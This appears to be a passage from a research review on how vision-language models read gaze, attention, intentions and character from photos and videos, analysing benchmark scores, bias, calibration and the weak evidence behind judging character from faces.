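Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) built *VL4Gaze*, a set of 489,000 questions and answers, from GazeFollow's images. On a random subset of the test questions, GPT-5 picked the correct gaze direction out of eight 43.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.5%. A small Qwen3-VL model trained on VL4Gaze reached 85.2%. A lack of suitable training therefore seems to explain much of the weakness.

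VL4Gaze also tests whether models recognize ambiguous questions. If a photo shows two men in black suits and the question is what "the man in a black suit" is looking at, the model should answer that the description isn't unique. The test also includes descriptions that fit nobody. It doesn't cover cases where the question clearly identifies a person but their gaze is ambiguous, because their eyes are hidden or they could be looking at either of two objects.

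The commercial models' F1 scores on this task were between 0.65 and 0.70. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of "ambiguous" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of ambiguous questions that the model finds. On a test where half of the questions are ambiguous, a model that called every question ambiguous would score 0.67, so scores in this range can reflect very little ability. The trained model scored 0.98, but another Qwen3-VL model had written and checked the descriptions, so the trained model may have partly learned how that model phrases vague descriptions. VL4Gaze doesn't measure confidence.

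More recent models do better on some questions. *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 vision-language models on 8,000 gaze questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the correct one of four directions 78.5% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.3%. Both were right more than 82% of the time about whether a person was making eye contact with the camera, close to the 84.7% achieved by the researchers' own specially trained model. On ambiguous descriptions, Gemini scored 0.62 out of 1 and GPT 0.05. These scores again measure only whether the answers were right, not how confident the models were in them.

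*Eyes on VLM*, by Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026), comes closer to measuring confidence. In one task, models mark the point a person is looking at. On 1,000 GazeFollow examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate of gaze direction was off by 16.4 degrees on average and ChatGPT 5.4's by 22.4. A specialised gaze model was off by 11.0 degrees, about the same as a human annotator's error on the full test set.

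The benchmark also requires a probability that the gaze target lies inside the picture. It scores these probabilities by average precision, which, like AUC, depends only on how they rank. If the ranking is random, average precision is roughly the share of people who are looking at something inside the picture.

On ChildPlay, a collection of videos of children and adults that the benchmark splits into single frames, three open vision-language models scored 0.944 to 0.946 at telling whether the target was inside or outside the frame. The specialised models scored 0.99. The paper calls the three models competitive with the specialised ones on this task, but its sample counts show that the target was inside the frame in 21,390 of 22,649 cases (94.4%), so a random ranking would score about 0.944. The three models' probabilities were therefore almost useless for telling the two situations apart.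 On a second video collection, where 64.6% of targets were inside the frame, the same models scored 0.67 to 0.68, again only slightly better than a random ranking.

The benchmark doesn't report calibration. But a model whose probabilities barely separate the cases can at best be calibrated like a forecaster who predicts the same average chance of rain every day.

### From gaze to attention

Even if a model correctly identifies that the man in the meeting is looking at the laptop, he may be thinking about something else. A photo also captures only a fraction of a second, in which his eyes may just be passing over the screen.

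Interest is even harder to infer, because people often have to look at things that bore them. Suppose half the audience finds a presentation interesting, and at a given moment 90% of the interested people and 80% of the bored ones are looking at the slides. Out of 100 people, 45 interested and 40 bored ones are looking, so the chance that someone who is looking is interested is 45 / 85, or 53%. Knowing exactly where a person is looking raises the probability by only three percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is the same as for scowls and anger.

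Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, found that a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model associated a direct gaze with engagement and an indirect one with disinterest. They link such misreadings to larger errors, as when the model mistook a police interrogation for a hospital scene.

The term "shared attention" can mislead in the same way. In *Eyes on VLM*, it means only that two people are looking at the same thing. Two strangers reading the same departure board meet this definition even if neither has noticed the other.

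### Intentions in photographs

Wen and colleagues tested four models on 30 photos, mostly from stock-image sites. The models had to describe in one sentence what each person intended, thought or felt, then name the visual cues and predict what might happen next. Answers earned one point if they matched the researchers' description and half a point if they were partly correct. On intentions, GPT-4 scored 27 out of 30, GPT-4o-mini 27.5, DeepSeek 17 and LLaVA, another small open model, 7.5.

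None of the four models recognized that a person was about to cheat in an exam. They described the person as "focused" or "multitasking". If the main clue was a glance at a neighbour's paper, the reliance on head direction over eye direction could explain the mistake, but the study doesn't establish the cause, and one scenario isn't enough to show a general weakness. In a real exam hall, a sideways glance would be weak evidence of cheating, since honest students look around too.

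The high scores need similar caution because the researchers chose images with clear cues and left out ambiguous ones. One of them wrote the reference answer for each photo and another evaluator checked it, so GPT-4's 90% measures its agreement with observers on easy pictures. The study did not record how confident the models were, but it found that smaller models sometimes named the right intention and justified it with cues they had misread.

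Intentions also depend on what people believe, and a photo rarely shows that. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of Jessica, who tells Kevin to look for a magazine in a bedroom cabinet, where he finds nothing. Jessica was trying to help if she thought the magazine was in the cabinet, but she was probably misleading him if she thought it was on the table. A photo of her pointing at the cabinet would look the same in both cases.

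A related error is to credit the people in a scene with information that only the model has. Liao and colleagues tested this with written records of events in which an object moved without a character seeing it. Without a separate record of what each character had perceived, their system answered only 22% of the questions about the character's belief correctly, although it always identified the object's real location. Adding such records raised the figure to 99%. Given a photo of someone approaching a man from behind, a model may similarly describe the man as aware of the person when he isn't. The paper's results are accuracies, and the "calibration" in its subtitle means adjusting how much each piece of evidence counts.

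### Finding a hidden ball

A test of social inference can have a factual answer that the picture doesn't show. For *Spot The Ball*, Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the ball from 150 photos of soccer, basketball and volleyball and laid a grid of 60 cells over each. People and models had to choose the cell where the ball had been, using clues such as the players' eyes and posture.

People guessed the ball's location correctly 20% to 34% of the time, depending on the sport. The four models, which were small or have since been superseded, were right at most 17% of the time. The ball covered a little over two cells on average, so random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The models therefore used some relevant information, but apparently not much from the players' gaze. About 90% of the models' guesses were near a player, compared with 65% to 75% of people's guesses and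 52% of the actual balls. Telling the models to pay attention to pose and gaze didn't reliably help.

The researchers didn't ask for confidence but did collect up to 50 guesses per image from each model. The models' guesses were less accurate than people's but also less spread out over the grid, so a user who took the narrower spread as a sign of certainty would think the models were more certain than people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 50 different people vary more than one model answering repeatedly, and the models' sampling settings also affect the spread.

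The benchmark tests whether a model can infer where players are directing their attention, but not what they intend to do with the ball.

### Reading the Mind in the Eyes

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test is one of the most widely used measures of how well people recognize mental states. It consists of 36 black-and-white photos of the area around a person's eyes. Each comes with four words, such as "bored", "arrogant", "flustered" and "preoccupied", and the test-taker chooses the one that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Guessing yields nine correct answers on average.

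Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, gave the test to two early systems that could process images. ChatGPT-4 got 26 and 27 right in two attempts, close to a British comparison group's average of 26.2. Google's Bard got 10 and 12, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

ChatGPT-4 gave the same answer to 34 of the 36 questions in both attempts, including most of those it got wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that its errors weren't random. A user who asks twice and gets the same word therefore learns little about whether it is right.

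A later paper, *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024), compared GPT-4o with people on the original Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test and on a version that uses racially diverse faces and avoids gender stereotypes. It concluded that GPT-4o can read mental states from the eyes, but what a high score means is disputed.

*What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such measures, reports that the test's correct answers rest on expert consensus. The test has no record of what the photographed people were thinking, so a score of 27 means that the test-taker agreed with the experts on 27 questions. The review adds that as many as ten questions may be so easy or so hard that they hardly distinguish between test-takers.

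Scores also depend on vocabulary, since someone who isn't sure what "flustered" means will struggle to choose it, however well they read faces. In *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) developed a shorter version and found that scores on it were strongly related to vocabulary and only moderately related to emotion perception and empathy. This is a particular problem when comparing people with language models, which have very large vocabularies. The test is also available online, so its questions and answers may be in a model's training data.

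It isn't clear that the questions in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test measure a single ability. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, analysed nine sets of scores, each from between 558 and 9,267 people. Neither of two theories about how the questions group together fitted any of the nine sets, and the researchers found no better explanation based on several abilities.

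*Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* reports mixed evidence on the test from a review of 1,461 studies. Internal consistency, which is high when people who do well on some questions also do well on the others, ranged from 0.17 to 0.96, and more than half of estimates were below 0.70. The study still used the test, partly because scores correlate at 0.49 with scores on a measure about characters in a short story. So the test probably measures something related to understanding other minds, mixed with vocabulary and the recognition of emotional displays.

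Scores on the test count correct choices and ignore confidence.

### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy can also hide a preference for one answer. *FriendBench*, by Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026), shows this by asking whether two people already know each other, a question with a factual answer. The benchmark uses 20-second clips of 96 pairs, half of them strangers, discussing questions such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. The researchers tested 26 models and about 90 people per format, using transcripts, sound alone, or video with sound. A photo would show much less than these videos.

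With video, people's majority vote was right for 71.9% of the pairs. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 66.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. But people were about equally accurate on familiar pairs and strangers, whereas Gemini was right about 91.7% of the strangers and only 41.7% of the familiar pairs.

Signal detection theory measures a judge's ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from any tendency to prefer one answer. It assumes that each clip gives the judge some evidence that the pair know each other. The amount of evidence follows a bell-shaped distribution across clips, with a higher average for familiar pairs than for strangers. The judge answers "familiar" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

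A hit is a familiar pair that the judge calls familiar, and a false alarm is a pair of strangers that the judge calls familiar. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c, are then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. The criterion is zero for a balanced judge, positive for one that favours "stranger" and negative for one that favours "familiar".

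Consider two invented judges who see equal numbers of familiar pairs and strangers.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False alarms | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| d′ | 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03 | 0.524 + 0.524 = 1.05 |
| c | −½ (1.282 + 0.253) = −0.77 | −½ (0.524 − 0.524) = 0 |
| Accuracy | (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 65% | (0.70 + 0.70) / 2 = 70% |

The judges are almost equally good at telling the pairs apart. Judge A is less accurate because it says "familiar" too readily.

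In FriendBench's video test, people's majority vote had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.16 and a criterion (c) of 0.06. Gemini 3.5 Flash had nearly the same sensitivity, 1.12, but a criterion of 0.77. Signal detection theory predicts that Gemini would be right about 71% of the time, as often as the human majority, if its threshold were at the midpoint (c = 0).

The bias differed between models. With sound alone, one model answered "familiar" for every pair, while another answered "strangers" for every pair it judged. Girard and colleagues therefore doubt that the models had simply learned how often people recorded together are strangers. If they had, their biases should be more alike.

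The human raters were also 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average with video than with sound alone, but the best model's accuracy was the same in both formats. So the video results don't show that Gemini was using cues from people's faces and bodies.

### What bias means for confidence

FriendBench's prompt asked the models for a confidence between 0 and 1, but the reported results cover only their labels. The example of the invented judges can still show what calibrated confidence would require.

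Judge A calls 90 of 100 familiar pairs and 60 of 100 pairs of strangers "familiar", so 90 of its 150 "familiar" answers (60%) are correct. Of its 50 "stranger" answers, 40 (80%) are correct. If it always gave its confidence as 65%, which is its overall accuracy, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, but it would be overconfident by 5 points when it answered "familiar" and underconfident by 15 points when it answered "stranger". A biased model's calibration should therefore be checked separately for each answer.

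The threshold can also make a judge overconfident. When familiar pairs and pairs of strangers are equally common, the odds that a pair exactly at the threshold is familiar are e raised to the power d′ × c. For judge A, this is e^(1.03 × −0.77), or about 0.45, which corresponds to a probability of 31%. Judge A therefore labels some pairs "familiar" when the evidence suggests they are more likely to be strangers. If it attaches at least 50% confidence to every label it chooses, as a model with two options naturally would, it is overconfident about all of these pairs.

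The same formula implies that Gemini 3.5 Flash called a pair familiar only when the evidence made familiarity at least about 70% likely. An unbiased judge would do the same if it expected 30% of pairs to be familiar.

Temperature scaling can't correct such a bias in a two-way choice, because it moves probabilities towards or away from 50% but never across it, so the model keeps the same label. A correction has to shift the threshold, and the right shift depends on how common each kind of case is. The next table shows what happens to the invented judges if only one pair in ten is familiar and their hit and false-alarm rates stay the same.

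| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45% | 70% |
| "Familiar" answers that are correct | 14% | 21% |
| "Stranger" answers that are correct | 97% | 95% |

Neither d′ nor c has changed, but 60% confidence in judge A's "familiar" answers, which was exactly right before, is now 46 points too high.

Models can show the same kind of bias when they answer questions about gaze in still images. *Eyes on VLM* tested an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on balanced sets of yes/no questions about pairs of people in single video frames. The paper reports F1 and the share of "yes" answers, which together determine the hits and false alarms.

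| Question | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | "Yes" answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are they looking at each other? | 93% | 41% | 1.69 | −0.61 | 69% |
| Is A looking at B? | 73% | 36% | 0.97 | −0.13 | 67% |
| Are they looking at the same thing? | 75% | 64% | 0.33 | −0.51 | 54% |

The model was fairly sensitive to eye contact between two people but said "yes" too often. It was also biased, and close to guessing, when asked whether they were looking at the same thing. Yet its F1 score on that question was 0.63, not much lower than the 0.70 it scored on whether one person was looking at the other. Always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. When the researchers removed the image and gave the model only the positions of the heads, it still answered "yes" to more than 90% of the questions about eye contact.

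## Judging character from a face

People often agree when they judge a stranger's character from a photo. According to *Why is the literature on first impressions so focused on White faces?*, people form consistent impressions of faces they have seen for less than a tenth of a second, and five-year-olds' judgments already resemble those of adults. Vision-language models now make these judgments too. As with emotion labels, a model can be well calibrated to people's impressions but wrong about the character of the person in the photo.

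### Why people agree

Some of the shared cues are fairly permanent, such as face width, babyish features, or how masculine or feminine the face looks. Others change with the person's expression. *Preferential looking studies of trustworthiness detection confound structural and expressive cues* notes that people are more likely to judge smiling faces trustworthy and angry faces untrustworthy. In an experiment described in CCD's *Developing cognitive models of facial first impressions*, the expression in a photo affected impressions as much as the person's identity did. The same man can therefore look honest in one photo and dishonest in another, although his character hasn't changed.

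Researchers disagree about where these associations come from. Over and Cook describe nativist accounts, in which at least some are innate, and a rival theory, Trait Inference Mapping, in which people learn them from experience. In either case, people could agree about a face and still be wrong. For example, if everyone grew up watching films with narrow-eyed villains, everyone might distrust people with narrow eyes.

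Agreement also looks stronger in averages than it is between individuals. Sutherland, Rhodes and colleagues, in *Do facial first impressions reflect a shared social reality?*, point out that the leading models of first impressions use ratings averaged over many observers, while individual observers differ substantially. If the ratings of any two people correlated at only 0.2, the average ratings of two panels of thirty people would correlate at (30 × 0.2) / (1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 0.88. A label based on thirty ratings can therefore be very stable even though any two raters would often disagree, and its stability is not evidence that it accurately describes the person in the photo.

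Impressions of character also affect judgments of what someone feels or intends. Lin, Keles and colleagues (2025), in *How trait impressions of faces shape subsequent mental state inferences*, showed participants neutral faces with short scenarios and asked how strongly each person would feel a certain mental state. Other participants rated the same faces on 13 traits. The trait ratings predicted the answers for all 60 mental states, with an average correlation of 0.88. For 47 of the states, the trait ratings explained some variation that the expressions visible in the "neutral" photos didn't. When the researchers digitally altered a face to suggest a different character, judgments of the person's mental state changed. An annotator who thinks a man in a photo looks hostile may therefore be quicker to label him angry, and a model trained on that label learns both judgments.

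### Are first impressions accurate?

The psychologist Alexander Todorov, whose laboratory built some of the best-known models of first impressions, is also a prominent critic of the idea that these impressions are accurate. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) quotes the preface to his book *Face Value*, where he writes that psychologists in the early twentieth century found little evidence for accuracy, and that recent claims are "almost as exaggerated as those in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries". Physiognomy, the practice of reading character from facial features, was most popular in those two centuries.

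In *Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces*, Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's impressions were accurate and whether people knew how accurate they were. They concluded that the impressions were not accurate and that most people were overconfident about their accuracy. They used Bayesian analyses, which can measure evidence that there is no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one.

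Other researchers report weak links between faces and character. In *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021) ran two meta-analyses of whether people who look trustworthy are trustworthy. Sutherland and Young (2022) cite that work for the view that trait impressions from faces have "at best only limited accuracy" and that everyday reliance on them is a problem. Clare Sutherland co-wrote both papers, so even a researcher who takes seriously the possibility that these impressions are somewhat accurate doesn't recommend relying on them. *Interpretation of Appearance* also reports that predicting personality from facial features was unsuccessful, although a few subtle links held up, such as one between women's faces and their openness.

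Whether people show any accuracy in judging character from a face can depend on how they are asked. In *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth*, men saw photos of women in pairs and chose the more faithful one. More often than chance, they picked the woman who hadn't reported cheating. But men who rated the women individually showed no accuracy. Someone who asks a vision-language model about a single photo is also asking for an individual rating.

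Researchers continue to report weak links between face shape and character. Dolan (2026), in *The shape of a leader's face*, reports on a study of world leaders over six decades. Leaders with wider faces (the distance between the cheekbones divided by the distance from the upper lip to the brow) were slightly more likely to start military action, especially in their first years in power. But leaders aren't a random sample of people. If countries in dangerous situations prefer tough-looking leaders, this pattern could appear even if wide-faced leaders were no more aggressive than others.

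Lin and colleagues suggest how an impression could become partly true. If people assume that a man who looks introverted doesn't want company, they may leave him alone, which makes him more isolated.

If the more optimistic researchers are right, looking trustworthy correlates with being trustworthy. When that correlation is r and both follow bell curves, the more trustworthy-looking of two random people is actually more trustworthy with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This probability is 53% for a correlation of 0.1, 56% for 0.2 and 60% for 0.3. Researchers therefore mostly disagree about whether a model should be 50% confident in such a judgment or a few points more, and neither position would justify 90% confidence.

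### How criminality seemed to show in faces

Some computer-vision studies have reported strong links between faces and criminality. Bowyer and colleagues examine two of them, in which Hashemi and Hall claimed 97% accuracy at telling criminals from non-criminals by their faces and Wu and Zhang claimed 89.5%. Both studies used older image classifiers, not vision-language models.

In Hashemi and Hall's data, every "criminal" photo came from one collection of police mugshots and every "non-criminal" photo came from five other face datasets. The mugshots were printed pictures digitized with a single model of camera, while the others were direct photos of people taken with various cameras. The mugshots were originally grayscale, and the researchers converted the other photos from colour. The mugshots were also PNG files, while the rest were JPGs. A classifier could use any of these differences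 to separate the two groups without learning anything about faces. One of the researchers later told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed with the journal to retract the paper.

Wu and Zhang used ID photos for both groups, but the criminals' photos came from police departments and the others came from the internet. Studies of human judges have had the same flaw. In one, participants seemed able to spot criminals, but the researchers had mixed mugshots with photos of students on a campus. A later study used photos from a single source and found that people were only slightly better than chance. The researchers concluded that participants probably based many of their decisions on things other than the face.

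Bowyer and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 1,721 mugshots and the same number of ordinary photos from another collection. They trained a simple classifier on 60% of these photos, and it classified 95.86% of the rest correctly. They then gave it 689 photos from a third collection, in which they expected almost no convicted criminals. It labelled 63% of those photos "criminal".

If this classifier had assigned 96% confidence to every answer, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated on the first test and overconfident by about 59 percentage points on the second. Its calibration on the first test would have depended on clues about where the photos came from that no longer worked on the new collection.

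The label "criminal" would be a problem even with better photos. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photos of one man: before he thinks of a crime, after he decides to commit one, after he has done it, in prison and after his release. Labelling all five "criminal" makes sense only if some people are born criminals and it shows in their faces, while labelling only the later ones makes sense only if planning a crime, or being convicted of it, changes a face. Laws also vary by place and time, and a mugshot shows only that the police arrested someone.

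The researchers contrast criminality with emotion, which they consider a sound target because particular facial configurations correspond to particular emotions. This is too generous, since the predicted face appeared in only 22% of emotional episodes in the meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols. The researchers also propose that reviewers reject any study in which each label's images come from a different source, a safeguard that is useful for all of these tasks. They suggest that anyone who still wants to look for criminality in faces compare identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record, or two similar people cropped from the same group photo.

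Less extreme confounds also affect research on impressions. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024) warns that in photos taken in everyday settings, lighting, pose and expression may vary with the attribute being studied. Portraits have the same problem. Safra and colleagues trained an algorithm to rate the trustworthiness of portraits painted between 1500 and 2000, and took the rising ratings as evidence that people had come to trust each other more. Guest (2022) objects in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* that methodological problems confound this conclusion and that the algorithm resembles physiognomy. For example, a fashion for smiling in portraits could raise the ratings without any change in trust.

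### How models could learn the impressions

A study of CLIP, an earlier kind of model, provides evidence about how AI systems acquire these impressions. CLIP learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures on the web, and it scores how well a caption fits an image rather than answering questions in text. Some later vision-language models use it as their image encoder.

In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested 43 CLIP models on 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 people had rated each face on each of 34 attributes. To measure how strongly a model associated a face with being outgoing, the researchers subtracted the model's score for "a photo of someone who is shy" from its score for "a photo of someone who is outgoing". They then calculated the rank correlation between these differences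 and the average human ratings.

The models matched people best on attributes that people agree about. Across the 34 attributes, the correlation between human agreement and the models' similarity to humans was 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the model family. The amount of training data mattered too, as the average correlations for four attributes show.

| Attribute | 80 million training images | 400 million | 2 billion |
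|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Cute | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The models easily learned to recognize happiness, which usually shows as a smile, even from the smallest dataset, but they learned the impression of trustworthiness only from the largest. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that models generally need the largest dataset to learn attributes that can't be seen. Their own figures for "smart" don't fit that conclusion, since the models learned that impression about as well from 400 million images as from 2 billion.

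This is probably because the captions people write contain their first impressions, so a model that fits the captions better also reproduces those impressions better. More data of this kind helps a model predict what people will think of a face, but it can't help the model judge character unless the captions also contain information about how the people in the photographs behaved.

### Thirteen experiments on competence and trust

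Current vision-language models judge character from faces when asked. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments on four models, with 7,999 trials in total. On almost every trial, a model was shown two faces and had to choose one, for instance the more competent person.

The faces were computer-generated. Earlier researchers had collected ratings of many faces, worked out which features made people see a face as competent or trustworthy, and morphed ten base faces to have more or less of those features. Lehr and colleagues paired versions of the same base face that were 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart on the trait. They varied the order of the two faces and sometimes asked for the opposite trait, such as the less competent face. The "expected" choice was the one that people's ratings would predict.

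GPT-4o chose the expected face in 87.8% of trials on competence and 72.7% on trustworthiness. Relative to a coin toss, these are odds ratios of 7.2 (0.878 / 0.122) and 2.7. The researchers count anything above 4 as large. The effect grew with the difference between the faces. On trustworthiness, GPT-4o was near chance, at 53%, when the faces differed by 2 standard deviations, and reached 97% when they differed by 6.

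GPT-4o showed the same preferences on much more serious questions. It picked the less trustworthy-looking face 68.7% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. It picked the more competent-looking face 75.2% of the time when asked whom to hire as a university president, whose startup to invest in or who should manage a retirement portfolio.

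In 66% of trials, GPT-4o also judged the monkey that people had rated as nicer to be the more trustworthy of the pair. Lehr and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned general features rather than memorized labelled faces. The evidence is fairly weak because all the pairs came from only ten monkeys, so one or two distinctive animals could have shifted the result.

Three newer models repeated the experiments on competence and on hiring and investment. The table shows how often each chose the expected face.

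| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, 2 SD apart | Competence, 6 SD apart | Hiring and investment, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 70.0% | 98.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 84.0% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.5% | 92.5% | 89.4% |

All three newer models were significantly more biased than GPT-4o on hiring and investment. On competence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as biased as GPT-4o, and the other two were more biased. The newer models' greater reasoning ability evidently didn't make them discount the faces.

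Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would choose the more competent-looking face only 62.7% of the time, so the models may exaggerate the human bias. They also had GPT-4o rate some of the faces on a nine-point scale. The morphing explained 81% of the variation in its ratings and 3.6% of the variation in people's. They acknowledge that GPT-4o's greater uniformity could account for some of the difference. The human ratings came from many people with different tastes, while GPT-4o was in effect one rater answering repeatedly.

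These faces were generated, but PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* describes similar agreement between ChatGPT's and people's judgments on photos of real people with neutral expressions from the Chicago Face Database.

### What a forced choice can show about calibration

The models Lehr and colleagues tested could have declined to answer, but the study's design discouraged it. The researchers instructed them to rely on their instincts when uncertain. For the questions about serious crimes, the researchers first tried a larger set and dropped the ones GPT-4o wouldn't answer. The results therefore can't show how often models refuse such questions in ordinary use. For the questions about hiring and investment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 529 recorded trials instead of 540, so even if every missing trial was a refusal, it declined only 2% of the time.

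The experiments show that the faces influenced the choices, because a model that ignored the faces would have chosen the expected one about half the time. They don't show how confident the models were, because the article reports choices and ratings but no confidence. A model that assigns a 51% probability to one face belonging to the more competent person may choose that face every time, and so may a model that assigns 99%.

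The rates are also averages over pairs. A model that chooses the expected face in 70% of trials might give mixed answers on every pair, or it might always choose the expected face in seven of every ten pairs and the other face in the remaining three. In the second case, repeating a question would produce the same answer every time, with no sign of uncertainty.

Nor can the experiments show whether a model's confidence would be justified, since nobody with these faces exists. For real people, the bell-curve assumption used above gives the right confidence that the person who looks more competent is more competent. If their faces are d standard deviations apart in apparent competence, it is

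Φ(r × d / √(2 × (1 − r²))),

where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a value.

| Correlation between looking and being competent | 2 SD apart | 4 SD apart | 6 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 61% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 72% | 81% |

GPT-5 chose the expected face in 84%, 99% and 100% of trials at these distances. If its stated confidence were as high as its consistency, it would be badly overconfident in every cell of the table. The last column hardly matters in practice, because a typical pair 6 standard deviations apart would combine a face from the top 0.14% with one from the bottom 0.14%.

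A study of calibration would need photos of real people whose competence had been measured independently, the model's confidence in each answer, and an option for the model to say that the question can't be answered from a photo.

### Right ratings without the right cues

One response to judgments like these is to require a model to point to evidence. Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Prejudice?*, built a benchmark for this called MM-OCEAN, which consists of 1,104 videos of people speaking to a camera. They tested 27 models on a chain of three tasks:

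- **Rating:** give the person a score from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five personality traits.
- **Reasoning:** explain the ratings by citing behaviour in the video. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, grades the explanation.
- **Grounding:** answer multiple-choice questions about specific cues, such as when a brief change of expression occurs or what the person's hand does at a certain second.

The prejudice rate is the share of videos on which a model fails the grounding task, among the videos on which it passes the rating task:

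prejudice rate = P(fewer than half of the cue questions right | at least half of the ratings right).

A model passes the rating task on a video if it rates at least three of the five traits exactly right. If it passes on 60 videos but answers most of the cue questions correctly on only 30 of them, its prejudice rate is 50%.

The paper reports that, on average across the 27 models, 51.3% of correct ratings lacked grounding. The share ranged from 10.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 87.9% for GPT-4o-mini. Models passed all three tasks on an average of 10.4% of videos, and the best one, Gemini 3 Flash, did so on 33.5%.

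"Prejudice" is a strong word for what the rate measures, because the cue questions don't test which cues a model used for its rating. A model might rate someone as extraverted because of her broad smile and lively gestures, and still fail to say when her eyebrow moved. Models did worst at locating an action in the frame (31% average accuracy) and timing a small change of expression (35%). A model can also answer the cue questions correctly but base its rating on something else, such as the person's age or clothes.

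The published figures allow a rough test of whether GPT-5.5 rates traits more accurately when it recognizes the cues. It got 56.0% of individual ratings right. If its errors on the five traits were independent, it would get at least three right on 61% of all videos. On the videos where it answered most of the cue questions correctly, it got at least three right 63.5% of the time. Recognizing the cues seems to have made little difference to its ratings, so its prejudice rate of 15.5% mostly reflects how good it is at the cue questions.

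A deeper problem is that the ratings treated as correct are crowd workers' scores of 15-second video clips from First Impressions. Nobody checked these scores against how the people in the clips behave in the rest of their lives. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they study apparent personality.

The reference explanations depend on the same scores. An AI agent received the crowd's scores and a human-checked list of behaviours in each video, then wrote an analysis connecting the two. The behaviours are real, but the analysis only explains why the crowd judged the person as it did.

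Suppose a woman in a clip keeps glancing to the side and pausing, and the crowd rates her as highly neurotic. A model gives her the same rating, cites the glances and pauses, and answers the questions about when they happened. It passes all three tasks, even though she may be a calm person who was reading her lines from a card next to the camera.

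## Describing, hedging or refusing

Benchmarks score a model's labels, ratings and probabilities, but someone who asks a chatbot about a photo usually gets a sentence or two. How much they learn about the model's uncertainty depends on the wording, so even a well-calibrated model can mislead them if its replies leave that uncertainty out. Poor calibration does less harm if the model only describes what is visible.

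### Five replies to one question

Suppose a user uploads a photo from a dinner party and asks about a friend in it, "Is she upset with me?" The friend's lips are pressed together, her arms are crossed, and she is looking away from the camera. A model could reply in at least five ways.

| Reply | Example | What the user learns | What the user doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "Yes, she's upset with you." | The model's best guess | How likely it is to be wrong |
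| Number | "There's a 60% chance that she's upset with you." | How confident the model is | What else could explain her face |
| Hedge | "She may be upset, but she could also be tired or listening to someone outside the picture." | Some other explanations | How likely each explanation is |
| Description | "Her lips are pressed together, her arms are crossed and she's looking away." | What the photo shows | What it suggests about her mood |
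| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | That the model won't answer | Whether the photo contains any relevant evidence |

The question contains two claims, that the friend is upset and that the user is the reason. Her face and posture are weak evidence for the first claim, and the photo contains almost no evidence for the second. If there is a 60% chance that she is upset, and a third of upset guests would be upset with the user, the chance that both claims are true is only 20%. A model that replies "60%" may have estimated only whether she looks upset.

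Stating confidence as a number lets the user compare it with the stakes. But it's unclear whether the number refers to the chance that the person in the photograph would agree with the inference or the chance that most observers would. The number also may not reflect the reasons in the reply, since Yang and colleagues found that stated confidence was largely insensitive to them.

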